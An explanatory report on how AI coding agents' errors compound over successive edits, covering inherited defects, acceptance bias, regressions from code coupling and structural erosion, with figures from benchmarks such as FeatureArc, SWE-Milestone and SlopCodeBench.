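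In the 647 cases where the agent's earlier edits had passed all their tests, agents resolved 56.6% of the tasks when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. Over three tasks, the harm therefore came from errors in earlier edits rather than from building on agent-written code.

The gap was larger on larger tasks. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on 98 development goals from seven projects. The models scored above 80% when each goal started from the developers' code, but the best continuous run scored 38%. That score includes partial credit, and agents fully completed at most 13% of the goals in continuous work. Deng and colleagues also followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the test passed again or the run ended. Late in a run, most failing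 tests had been failing since an earlier goal or could no longer run. *SWE-Milestone* attributes more of the failure to regressions than *FeatureArc* does.

### What earlier edits leave out

When Jin and colleagues could trace a chain error to a single file, the earlier edit had left out a needed change about nine times as often as it had made an excess one. In one chain, from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the developers' fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because the other three were unchanged. In another chain, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a script that reproduced the bug but did not change the library itself.

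Excess edits can also make later edits fail. While fixing a bug in the library DSPy, GPT-5.5 also altered a file that the developers had left unchanged. The next bug required a change to the same file, and four previously passing tests then failed.

Omissions are probably more common because a bug report describes a symptom and seldom lists everything that has to change. They are also harder to find afterwards, since they leave nothing in the code for a later agent to read. But the nine-to-one ratio depends on Jin and colleagues' choice to compare each edit with the developers' fix. An agent that solved a bug in fewer files could appear to have left something out.

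Replaying a project's history can also make a reasonable edit count as an omission. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined some outdated names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the task needed it. Both versions passed their tests. The experiment then added later code from the project that still used the outdated names, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent had fixed only the symptoms. In a real project, though, whoever added that code would have seen immediately that the names did not exist.

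### Why the conversation history hardly helps

Models did little better on average when they could remember their earlier work. When Jin and colleagues let them keep the whole conversation from one bug to the next, average success was 36.9%, compared with 36.5% when each bug began with a fresh conversation. GPT-5.5 rose from 42.2% to 46.8%, but the other six models changed by no more than about two points.

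Jin and colleagues explain that the damage is already in the code before the model starts on the next bug, and a longer conversation does not undo it. Nobody has told the model that its earlier fix failed, so the work appears finished in the conversation and nothing prompts the model to check it again.

The agents in *FeatureArc* also kept their conversation history, but in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, they never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so noticing the error was a bigger obstacle than repairing it. The agents did not search much harder after a failure. Nine of the ten made only 4% to 18% more tool calls than after a success, and Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing in both cases.

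### Tests that share the agent's mistake

Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. The hidden tests of new behaviour passed in 52.7% of those stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the agent's own tests were failing at the end, the hidden tests still passed 45.2% of the time. These figures imply that the agent's own tests passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and 70% of the stages that failed them, so the agent's own tests were nearly useless as a final check.

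Testing may still have helped agents catch and fix many errors along the way, but a result at the end of a stage reflects only the errors that remain. Those are the errors an agent's tests are worst at finding. An agent that misunderstands a request tends to write the same misunderstanding into its test, so the test passes.

*FeatureArc* reports 239 stages in which an agent had no earlier failure to deal with, tested every requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. Faulty logic or a misread description caused 54.4% of these failures. To check whether the hidden tests were unfair, one of the researchers examined 60 of these stages. In 34, the description stated the requirement that the agent had missed. The requirement could be inferred from the descriptions in another 12, and from the existing code in the remaining 14.

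After a failed stage, a passing self-written test was even less reliable, as the hidden tests also passed only 24.5% of the time. Failing tests did not help much either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent blamed something unrelated or an older problem. It confirmed this in only 23 of the 321, by running the test on the code from before the stage.

### Accepting work that looks finished

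Agents also overlook errors in earlier attempts at the task they have been given. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected attempts at programming tasks that one agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. They gave five other models the original request and the code the first agent had left, without saying that the attempt had failed. For comparison, the same models also did the tasks from scratch.

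On tasks that involved changing a codebase, models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from a failed attempt, even though the median failed attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 72.2% of the tasks when it started from the beginning, but only 20.0% when it started from a failed attempt.

Li and colleagues call the cause acceptance bias. The agent uses the existing work to decide what remains to be done, without checking that work against the request. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. When the same models did the task from the beginning, they passed 73% to 88% of those tests.

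Acceptance bias helps explain why omissions survive. When the first agent missed a file that needed changing, the later models changed it in 7% to 15% of runs, compared with 40% to 48% when they started from scratch. Yet they opened such files in 38% to 64% of runs. No model ever discarded the earlier work and started again, although all five would have succeeded more often that way.

A model can recognise an error and still fail to recover from it. GPT-6 Sol identified the fault and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled. Three other models they examined in the same way identified the fault far less often. Even so, GPT-6 Sol did 32 points worse than when it started from the beginning.

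### A codebase with two states

In *FeatureArc*, agents passed 62.7% of first stages, and 70.1% of later stages when they had passed every earlier one. Multiplying these rates, as in pⁿ, gives a 44% chance of passing two stages (0.627 × 0.701), close to the 44.4% success rate on two-stage features. The same calculation gives about 15% for five stages (0.627 × 0.701⁴), but agents succeeded in only two of roughly 130 runs (1.5%) on features with five or more stages.

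Defects inherited from failed stages do little to explain the shortfall on long features, because nearly all the working features came from runs that passed every stage. Some long features had more than five stages, which lowers the prediction, but even at ten stages it would be 2.6%. Longer features may also have harder stages, or contain errors that an early stage's tests missed. The calculation cannot separate these causes, because the 62.7% and 70.1% come from features of all lengths. Peng and colleagues would instead multiply the success rates within each feature before averaging, which gives the matched baseline that a horizon residual requires.

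A two-state model shows how many failures inherited defects can add. Suppose that a codebase is either clean or damaged. In a clean codebase, an edit succeeds with probability a, and a failed edit leaves the codebase damaged. In a damaged codebase, an edit succeeds with a lower probability b. If nobody repairs anything, the codebase is still clean after k edits with probability aᵏ, and the chance that the next edit succeeds is

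b + (a − b) × aᵏ

This starts at a and falls towards b. In the independent-error model it would stay at a. The table uses 70% for a clean codebase and 15% for a damaged one, which are round figures based on *FeatureArc*.

| Edit | Chance that it succeeds, independent errors | Chance that it succeeds, two states | Chance of no failure so far, both models | Expected failures so far, independent errors | Expected failures so far, two states |
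|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2nd | 70% | 54% | 49% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3rd | 70% | 42% | 34% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5th | 70% | 28% | 17% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10th | 70% | 17% | 3% | 3.0 | 6.7 |

In the earlier calculation, a wrong step also made the next step more likely to be wrong, but one correct step restored the lower error rate. In this model, an edit can succeed without removing the old defect, so later edits remain more likely to fail until someone repairs it.

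If errors were independent, the exact rates would imply that agents pass 68% of the 263 stages in *FeatureArc*. The two-state model predicts 46%. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 50.4% of stages, a slightly easier standard than passing every test. Because the rates come from the same runs, this comparison checks the arithmetic more than it tests the model. But it shows how inaccurate a team's estimate would be if it measured an agent on clean code and assumed that the rate would hold.

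Let f be the chance that an edit damages a clean codebase, and r the chance that an edit repairs a damaged one. In the long run, the codebase is damaged for a fraction f/(f + r) of the time. In *FeatureArc*, agents noticed and repaired an earlier error in about 3.5% of the stages that followed a failure. Using that rate for r, the codebase would be damaged 90% of the time if f were 30%. If checks lowered f to 1% and r stayed the same, it would be damaged 22% of the time.

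A real codebase can be damaged in some parts and clean in others, so b depends on which part of the code an edit uses. The model also treats a codebase with one old defect the same as one with fifty. Pan and colleagues found that the disadvantage of working on the agent's own code grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. More codebases may have become damaged, as in the model, or the damage may have been getting worse, which the model leaves out.

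### With nobody watching

The agents in all these experiments worked without human review, the condition in which inherited defects are most likely. *FeatureArc* describes three closer forms of supervision, in which the user says that a stage failed, points out what is wrong or explains how to fix it, but it tests only the case in which the user says nothing. Many people work differently, since the user sent at least one further message in 43.5% of 8,728 programming sessions at Tencent. Just telling the agent that a stage had failed might help a great deal, because agents repaired most of the errors they noticed.

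Hiding the tests removed another safeguard. In most projects, the tests for one feature become part of the test suite, and the next agent can run them. Pan and colleagues recommend running them after every edit. Doing so would have exposed the lost line endings in unidiff before the second task began, provided someone other than the agent had written the test.

The hidden tests are imperfect. Peng and colleagues cite an audit whose verdicts differed from those of purpose-written tests in 1.4% of cases and from those of tests taken from pull requests in 32.4%. Much of the evidence on inherited defects relies on tests from projects' histories, though the researchers screened them. Such tests can reject working code that differs from the developers' version, for example because a function has a different name. Pan and colleagues therefore looked separately at inherited code that ran but behaved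 wrongly, and agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task.

Finally, the chains are short. Most have three steps, and the longest in *FeatureArc* has ten, while a busy project accepts that many edits in an hour. Ten steps are enough to show that one unnoticed error can spoil the next few edits to the same feature, but not whether the damage levels off, as in the two-state model, or keeps getting worse over thousands of edits.

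## Why an edit breaks behaviour it was not meant to touch

An edit can do exactly what the user asked and still break something else, as the discount edit broke the shop's refunds. The cause is coupling, the degree to which one part of a program depends on how another part behaves. Every useful program has some coupling, and it leads to regressions when whoever makes an edit cannot see the dependency from the code in front of them.

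### How parts of a program depend on each other

Shared functions are the most visible kind of coupling. The shop's basket and its refund page both call the discount function, so changing it affects both. A text search finds every place that calls the function by name, but an agent can still fail to update those calls. *SAFEdit* (2026), which sorts agents' failed edits by cause, gives the example of an agent that renames a function without updating its callers.

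Inheritance makes a shared function harder to trace. In Java, a class can inherit a method (a function that belongs to a class) from another class and replace it with its own version, which must match the original's parameters. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that agents fixing a bug sometimes reorganise code when the fix does not require it. If they add a parameter to an inherited method while doing so, the replacements in other classes no longer match.

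Two parts can also depend on each other through shared data. Suppose an agent changes the shop to store prices in cents instead of euros, and updates the basket, payments and refunds. A monthly sales report that reads the same records will now show 8,000 euros for an 80-euro coat. The report calls none of the functions the agent changed, so a search for those functions' names does not find it.

Duplicated logic creates a dependency with no link in the code. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, tested in November 2025, and found that agents often wrote similar functions again instead of sharing one. In one example, an agent had copied the code for connecting to an outside service into two functions, so a new access key would require a change to both. In the shop, the checkout might have its own copy of the discount rule.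 If an agent changes only the basket's copy, each copy still works as written, but customers see a basket total of 80 euros and are charged 90.

Undocumented assumptions are the hardest to search for. Deng and colleagues describe a case from Dubbo, a framework for programs that call each other over a network. Dubbo offers each parameter of an incoming call to a series of components until one accepts it and supplies a value. The task was to stop the last component from decoding data streams. The developers let it still accept streams but skip the decoding, while the agent made it reject them. The agent's version looks sensible, but three existing tests failed because the framework relied on the last component accepting streams.

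### Finding every affected place

An agent working in an unfamiliar codebase typically searches for words from the request, opens some of the matching files and looks up the names it finds there. It then makes its change, runs some tests and stops when they pass. If one of those tests covers a place the agent missed, the agent has another chance to fix it. Otherwise, the omission can cause a regression.

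Suppose an edit affects k places, and the agent finds each one and changes it correctly with probability q. If the misses are independent, the agent gets every place right with probability qᵏ. For example, if switching to storing prices in cents affects ten places and q is 95%, that probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance of getting one place right | 1 place | 5 places | 10 places | 20 places | 50 places |
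|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The arithmetic of pⁿ also applies inside a single edit, so the per-edit error rate e depends on the codebase as well as on the agent. With q at 99%, an agent has an error rate of 1% on an edit that affects one place and 18% on an edit that affects twenty. Each duplicate an agent leaves behind raises k for later edits, so errors can become more frequent as a codebase ages, even if agents search it as well as before.

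Some places are usually harder to find than others. Suppose that nine of the ten contain a name that the agent always finds, and that the tenth is the sales report, which it finds half the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance of getting all ten right is 50% instead of 60%. An agent can also find a place and fail to change it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents often opened a file that needed a change and left it as it was.

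*Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on upgrades of outside libraries, where a project has to adapt to a change someone else made to a shared function. In some failed runs, the agent identified the relevant change in the library but missed helper functions, types or calls that depended on it. One upgrade changed how the library handled numbers, which affected the project's comparison function and therefore what users saw when a number was too large. GPT-5.5 failed in all four configurations on 52.7% of the upgrades whose tests combined several changes in behaviour, and on 17.0% of those where only the test set-up changed. This gap is consistent with agents failing more often when a change affects more places, although upgrades that change several behaviours are probably harder in other ways too.

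There is little direct evidence for Zechner's claim that search gets worse as a codebase grows. DAPLab observed more failures as the number of files increased, including refactorings in which agents missed some components, but it published no rates. Deng and colleagues found that, among models running in the same agent program, those that read and searched more tended to score higher, but this may only be because better models read and search more.

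*TDAD* (2026) combined instructions to write tests first with an analysis of which code and tests an edit could affect. On 100 tasks, the number of existing tests that agents broke fell from 562 to 155, but the number of edits that broke at least one test hardly changed, from 26 of 86 to 25 of 74. This suggests that many regressions have causes other than a failure to find the affected code.

### One changed word

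An agent can also damage code it had no reason to change. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, describes a language model that was refactoring code, or reorganising it without changing what it does. While moving a block of code from one file to another, the model changed "break" to "continue".

Inside a loop, "break" ends the loop, while "continue" starts the next iteration. The original code logged an error and left the loop, but the moved code logged the error and kept looping endlessly, which crashed the system.

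People usually move code by cutting and pasting, so the copy is identical. A language model that writes the code out again can make a mistake at any token. In a comment under the post, David Leppik estimated that large refactorings by language models contain one or two bugs per 500 changed lines. At one bug per 500 lines, 99.8% of lines are correct, but a 500-line refactoring has a 37% chance of containing no bugs. Leppik noted that the tool's developer planned to let the model copy and paste instead.

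That remedy deals with this slip, but Schneier considers the larger problem much harder to solve. Another commenter was surprised that the team had relied on human review when automated tests could have compared the old and new behaviour. But this line ran only after something else had gone wrong, and Leppik pointed out that teams often decide such code isn't worth testing. An agent's slips are most likely to survive in code that has few tests, whether or not it makes more of them there.

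### New features arrive while old behaviour fails

*SWE-Milestone* has unusually extensive regression tests. Its development goals, or milestones, come from projects in five programming languages, with 9 to 23 per project. The developers' version of a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files on average. The agent receives a milestone once it has submitted that milestone's prerequisites, and it cannot revise submitted work.

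The agents scored above 80% on separate tasks but at most 38.03% when working on their own code. The drop was steepest for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The score combines two measures. Recall here is the share of tests of new behaviour that the agent makes pass, which is unrelated to recall in searching. Precision compares the tests that the agent fixes with those that it breaks:

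recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The added 1 keeps precision defined when an agent fixes nothing and breaks nothing. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

An agent can have low precision even when it breaks only a small fraction of existing behaviour. In the Dubbo project, most milestones have one test of new behaviour. An agent that passes this test but breaks three old ones has a recall of 100%, a precision of 2/5, or 40%, and a score of 57%. Yet more than 99.9% of Dubbo's roughly 6,900 tests of existing behaviour still pass.

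All 15 combinations of model and agent program had lower precision than recall. The best one, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had 37% precision and 55% recall. Deng and colleagues also kept a running total of each measure across milestones, which rises in a straight line if every milestone contributes equally. The total for recall stayed close to a straight line, especially for the strongest models, while the total for precision flattened for every model. They concluded that agents can still build features but fail to prevent regressions from accumulating.

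The flattening doesn't establish that each new edit breaks more than the one before. Precision treats a test as covering existing behaviour if it passes in the developers' code before the milestone. So a test that the agent broke earlier and never repaired would count as broken again at every later milestone. Suppose an agent fixes ten tests and newly breaks five at each milestone, and never repairs the ones it broke. Its precision is 69% at the first milestone, 31% at the fifth and 18% at the tenth, although each edit breaks the same number of working tests.

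The same definition does not separate regressions from inherited defects. If an agent never gets a feature to work, the tests of that feature count as tests of existing behaviour at the next milestone, because the developers' version passes them. Their failures then lower precision as if the agent had broken something that once worked.

Deng and colleagues followed the tests that Claude Opus 4.6 broke and recorded an event for each test at each milestone, such as a new failure, an inherited failure or a recovery. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the agent's code with the developers' code and classified the original errors as faulty logic, omissions or unnecessary changes.

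Faulty logic caused about 57% of the recorded events. In 17% of all events, it prevented a test from running at all, as happens when code no longer compiles. One such error can stop a large part of a test suite from running. The percentages count events, so an error that persists through ten milestones weighs more than one that the agent repairs immediately. Even so, they suggest that lasting damage comes more often from changing the right place in the wrong way than from missing a place that needed changing.

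In the first half of a run, the agents needed fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. Later, as errors accumulated, they needed more turns, and near the end some edited the same files repeatedly while others gave up early. Repeated editing with little testing was associated with the lowest scores.

These results come from models of early 2026 and are weak evidence of which of those models was best. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between any two of the top five entries in the number of milestones fully completed. The drop from separate to continuous work is much larger than the differences between those models.

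### Why the published rates differ

*FeatureArc*, which had agents extend one feature in several stages, found regressions in only 3.3% to 7.3% of otherwise successful runs. This does not necessarily contradict *SWE-Milestone*, because the two studies count different things. For a third measurement, Cuadron and Gupta, at Amazon, gave ten newer models 280 series of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the previous request had left it.

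| Study | Edits per run, on average | What counts as a regression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FeatureArc* | 3.6 | Every stage worked when finished, but the complete feature fails at the end | 7.3% of runs in which every stage worked |
| *FeatureArc* | 3.6 | The complete feature works, but older behaviour fails | 3.3% of runs with a working feature |
| *FeatureArc* | 3.6 | Older behaviour fails at the end, whether or not the feature works | 11.1% of all runs |
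| Cuadron and Gupta | 20 | A test passes before a request and fails after it | 35% of all runs |
| Deng and colleagues | 14 | A test passes in the developers' code and fails in the agent's | Precision of 38% at best |

The two lowest rates leave out runs in which the agent had already failed. An agent that gets a new feature wrong may well break old behaviour in the same edit, and the 11.1% rate for all runs includes those cases.

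Much of the remaining difference comes from run length. If 11.1% of runs with 3.6 stages end with broken older behaviour, the rate per stage is about 3%. Cuadron and Gupta recorded regressions in 1,403 of 55,545 requests, or 2.5%. At that rate, 40% of 20-request runs (1 − 0.975²⁰) would contain at least one regression, close to the 35% they observed. The comparison is rough because the two studies test different behaviour, but it removes most of the apparent conflict between 3.3% and 35%.

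The number of regression tests also matters, because a study can only count the breakages its tests detect. The average milestone in *SWE-Milestone* has 6,218 tests of existing behaviour, while *TDAD* used roughly 9,200 in total across its 100 tasks. *FeatureArc* does not report its number. The breakage rate also depends on whether a study counts tests or edits. Without the extra information, the agents in *TDAD* broke 6% of the existing tests, but about 30% of their edits broke at least one.

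The share of failures that are regressions also depends on how often agents fail in other ways. In *FeatureArc*, agents failed 37% of the first stages, so regressions, at about 3% per stage, were a small part of the problem. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents failed the tests of the new request only about 6.5% of the time. A regression alone was the first failure in 31% to 45% of the series that went wrong, depending on the model.

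### How unrelated is the broken behaviour?

Agents mostly broke their own recent work. Cuadron and Gupta examined 1,251 regressions in which a previously passing test failed. In 1,111 of them (89%), the broken tests included some for a feature that the same agent had added earlier in the series. Only 126 regressions broke tests from the original project alone.

One reason is that successive requests often concern the same part of a program. Another is that agents could run the original project's tests, which were in the codebase, but could not see the tests for the features they had added earlier. The 2.5% rate is therefore probably too high for a team that adds each feature's tests to its test suite. It may be too low for large projects, because many of these codebases were small.

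In one case, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators stackable. Decorators are labels that change how a function behaves. The agent checked the project's history for older behaviour it had to preserve, found that the decorators had been added in the latest commit, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It had written that commit itself, in a conversation it could no longer read. It redesigned the decorators, and two tests of its earlier work failed.

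Edits therefore do sometimes break unrelated behaviour, but most edits by current models break nothing that the tests can detect, and most of the damage falls on recently added features. Even a 2.5% rate would produce about 25 edits with a regression in every 1,000 if no further checks caught them. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, broke something in 22.9% of its runs, which corresponds to about 1.3% per request, or 13 in 1,000.

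It is less clear whether regressions become more frequent as a codebase grows. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on repeated rounds of maintenance, and most of them caused at least one regression in more than three quarters of their runs. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20, but if there were no trend, at least 12 would show a rise about a quarter of the time by chance.

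The series of 20 requests give somewhat stronger evidence. Among series without an earlier failure, the chance that the next request would fail or break something rose from an average of 3.7% in the first five requests to 5.3% in the last five, and it did not fall for any of the ten models. But an agent has no earlier features to break at the first request and 19 at the twentieth, so the chance would rise somewhat even if the agent searched the code equally well throughout.

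## Code that works but becomes harder to change

A program can pass every test and still get harder to change. Suppose the shop's agents put each new feature into the checkout function: first vouchers, then delivery charges, then gift wrapping. Customers pay the right amount, so these edits contain no defects. But whoever makes the next edit must read a longer function with more conditions, which may take more time or lead to more mistakes. Meir Lehman described this tendency in human-written software in 1980. If agent-written code has it too, agents' edits could become less reliable even when checks catch every error.

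*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways that working code becomes harder to change. In structural erosion, a program's complexity builds up in a few functions that are already complex. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Neither measures whether the program gives correct answers, so a program with no bugs can score badly on both.

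### Calculating erosion and verbosity

The erosion measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as "if" conditions. Each function then has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The square root stops long but simple functions from dominating the result. A shop with three functions might look like this:

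| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Refund | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Checkout | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only checkout has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 96/133, or 72%. Suppose an agent then adds vouchers, which take six decisions and 36 lines. If it puts them into checkout, that function reaches a complexity of 18 and a mass of 180, and erosion rises to 83%. If it writes a separate voucher function, with a complexity of 7 and a mass of 42, erosion falls to 55%, though customers see no difference.

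The measure is unstable for small programs. Splitting checkout into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion from 72% to zero, although the program's decision logic would stay the same.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. They measure verbosity as the share of lines that match a pattern or duplicate the structure of other lines.

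### Thirty-six growing programs

The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into 3 to 8 checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint the agent builds a small program from scratch, and at each later one it extends its own code to meet a new specification. The specification describes only the commands or web requests the program accepts and the results it returns, so the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation.

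In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version searches only Python files for fixed text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by code structure, the fourth can also correct what it finds, and the fifth adds three more languages. If the agent scatters assumptions about Python through the first version, it has to rework them when it adds languages in the second and fifth.

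Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the increase in verbosity came from copying, since structural duplication grew by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources. The tool's main function, where the program starts, grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Its mass under the formula grew about eighteenfold. The first version used Python's standard component for reading command-line options. The last version used its own code instead, with two branches for each of seven options. A single shared function could have replaced all fourteen branches, because they followed the same template.

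No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Without the earlier tests, the figure was 28.1%. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. Agents passed all of these at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times.

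These pass rates make the programs look worse than they were, because one failed test out of hundreds fails the whole checkpoint. In a blog post about an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark, Orlanski describes a circuit simulator written by Claude Opus 4.6 whose main function reached 1,122 lines. The program contained four copies of the same sorting routine. One was a shared helper that other code called nine times, but the agent never replaced the three older copies with it. At the last checkpoint, the program passed 553 of 557 tests.

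Newer models write less verbose code, but the code is about as eroded. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists 34 runs. Among the models released since the original 15, verbosity ranges from 0.16 to 0.39, compared with 0.32 to 0.51 for the original models. Erosion ranges from 0.47 to 0.79, compared with 0.49 to 0.76. Snorkel AI publishes only averages for each model, so it is unclear whether the newer models' code still gets worse during a run. GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.3% of checkpoints, the highest share on the page. That is 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5 passed.

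### Is the comparison with human code fair?

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 past versions of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
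| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Popularity makes little difference to a project's scores, even if successful projects attract good programmers. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 for erosion and 0.21 for verbosity, close to the figures for famous ones. The two-hour time limit probably explains little of the agents' results, because 13 of the 15 models needed less than 15 minutes per checkpoint on average.

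The comparison of speeds is much weaker than the comparison of levels. A step for an agent is a whole new set of features in a young program, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled versions, which may be a week or several years. Many of the human projects were also large when first sampled, whereas the agents started from nothing. A fair test would have people build the same 36 programs, which nobody has done.

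The verbosity patterns also put agents at a disadvantage because Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on waste they had seen in agents' code. A high score doesn't necessarily ruin a project. Hugging Face's transformers library, one of the most widely used in machine learning, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate copy of similar code for each type of model.

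Another factor is the standard prompt, which told agents to meet the specification in full and added, "That is all you need to do." Human maintainers expect to keep working on their code, while these agents had no reason to think that anyone would extend theirs.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tested three GPT models with two other prompts that did ask for quality. One listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then improve its structure.

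The list of bad habits lowered average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, and verbosity by 28% to 36%. With the list in the prompt, erosion averaged 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, both below the human average of 0.34. The excess erosion in these two models' code therefore depended largely on what the prompt asked for.

But the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, by an average of 1.3 percentage points, about as fast as without the prompts. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the run when it was given the list of bad habits. If the average pace continued, GPT-5.5's erosion would pass the human average after about ten more checkpoints. A team that relies on such a prompt can delay reorganising the code, but will eventually have to do it.

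The code was better structured, but fewer programs were correct. The share of checkpoints that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the list of bad habits and 3.6 points with the planning prompt, while the cost per checkpoint rose by 12%. For GPT-5.5, the number of checkpoints that passed every test fell from 29 to 18 with the list and to 16 with the planning prompt.

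The wording of the first prompt may explain part of the continued decline. From the second checkpoint on, it included an instruction to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages agents from reorganising old code. It also discouraged both oversized functions and large numbers of helper functions, although splitting an oversized function creates helpers. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the code also declined under the planning prompt, which included an instruction to restructure at every checkpoint.

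### Agents copy the code around them

Another reason for the decline may be that agents imitate the code they find, as Horthy argued. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small web application for managing tasks and projects, using six details that a programmer can write in two equally correct ways. For example, a function can pick a label through a chain of if-else conditions or look it up in a table.

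When the codebase had no relevant examples, all four agents preferred the same option for each detail. Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the existing files to use the other option and asked the agents for the same feature. The agents abandoned their preference in 359 of 360 trials.

Copying an existing pattern can add to erosion. An agent that finds a chain of conditions in the code may extend it, even if it would otherwise have written a lookup table. Each new case then adds another decision to the code, whereas a table would need only another entry.

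Nearby code influenced agents far more than distant code. When agents added a feature for tasks, and the three existing task files used one option while the three project files used the other, they followed the task files 96% of the time. Poor code is therefore likely to spread mainly within its own part of a codebase. The exact file also mattered. In one setting, moving a single example from one task file to another raised the share of agents that copied it from 0% to 100%.

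These trials show how readily agents copy existing code, but they don't show that agents prefer bad code to good. Both options worked, and the prompt included an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions. Many real projects use the same instruction, which keeps good code consistent but also preserves bad patterns.

A written rule can stop the copying. Zhu and colleagues gave two of the agents new instructions that conflicted with all the existing code. With a rule stating the preferred option and its priority, the agents wrote working code in the new style in 59 of 60 trials. They did so in 38 with an example but no rule, and in none without guidance. Quality prompts may have had only a weak effect on the rate of decline because they are less specific. "Return identifiers as text" settles one choice, while "no oversized functions" leaves the agent to decide when a function is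 too large and how to divide it.

Rules can also do damage when outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave agents 40 small projects in which the standing instructions contradicted the code. The new code followed the instructions in 90.1% of choices. One of the two agents, Codex CLI, also rewrote working code to match the outdated instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority in any conflict raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and ended the rewriting.

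### Does erosion make later edits fail?

Erosion supports the compounding argument only if it makes later edits fail more often or cost more. The best evidence so far shows a modest effect on cost and almost none on failure rates.

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether the state of the code at one checkpoint predicted the agent's result at the next. A correlation of 0 means two quantities are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly.

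| Property of the code | Correlation with passing the next checkpoint | Correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Total lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will pass. Length predicts both outcomes better, but this may be partly because later checkpoints have longer programs and possibly harder tasks. Changing the threshold from 10 to 8 or 12, or giving length more or less weight, did not change the overall pattern. Much of the 2.2-fold rise in cost may therefore reflect larger programs rather than badly organised ones.

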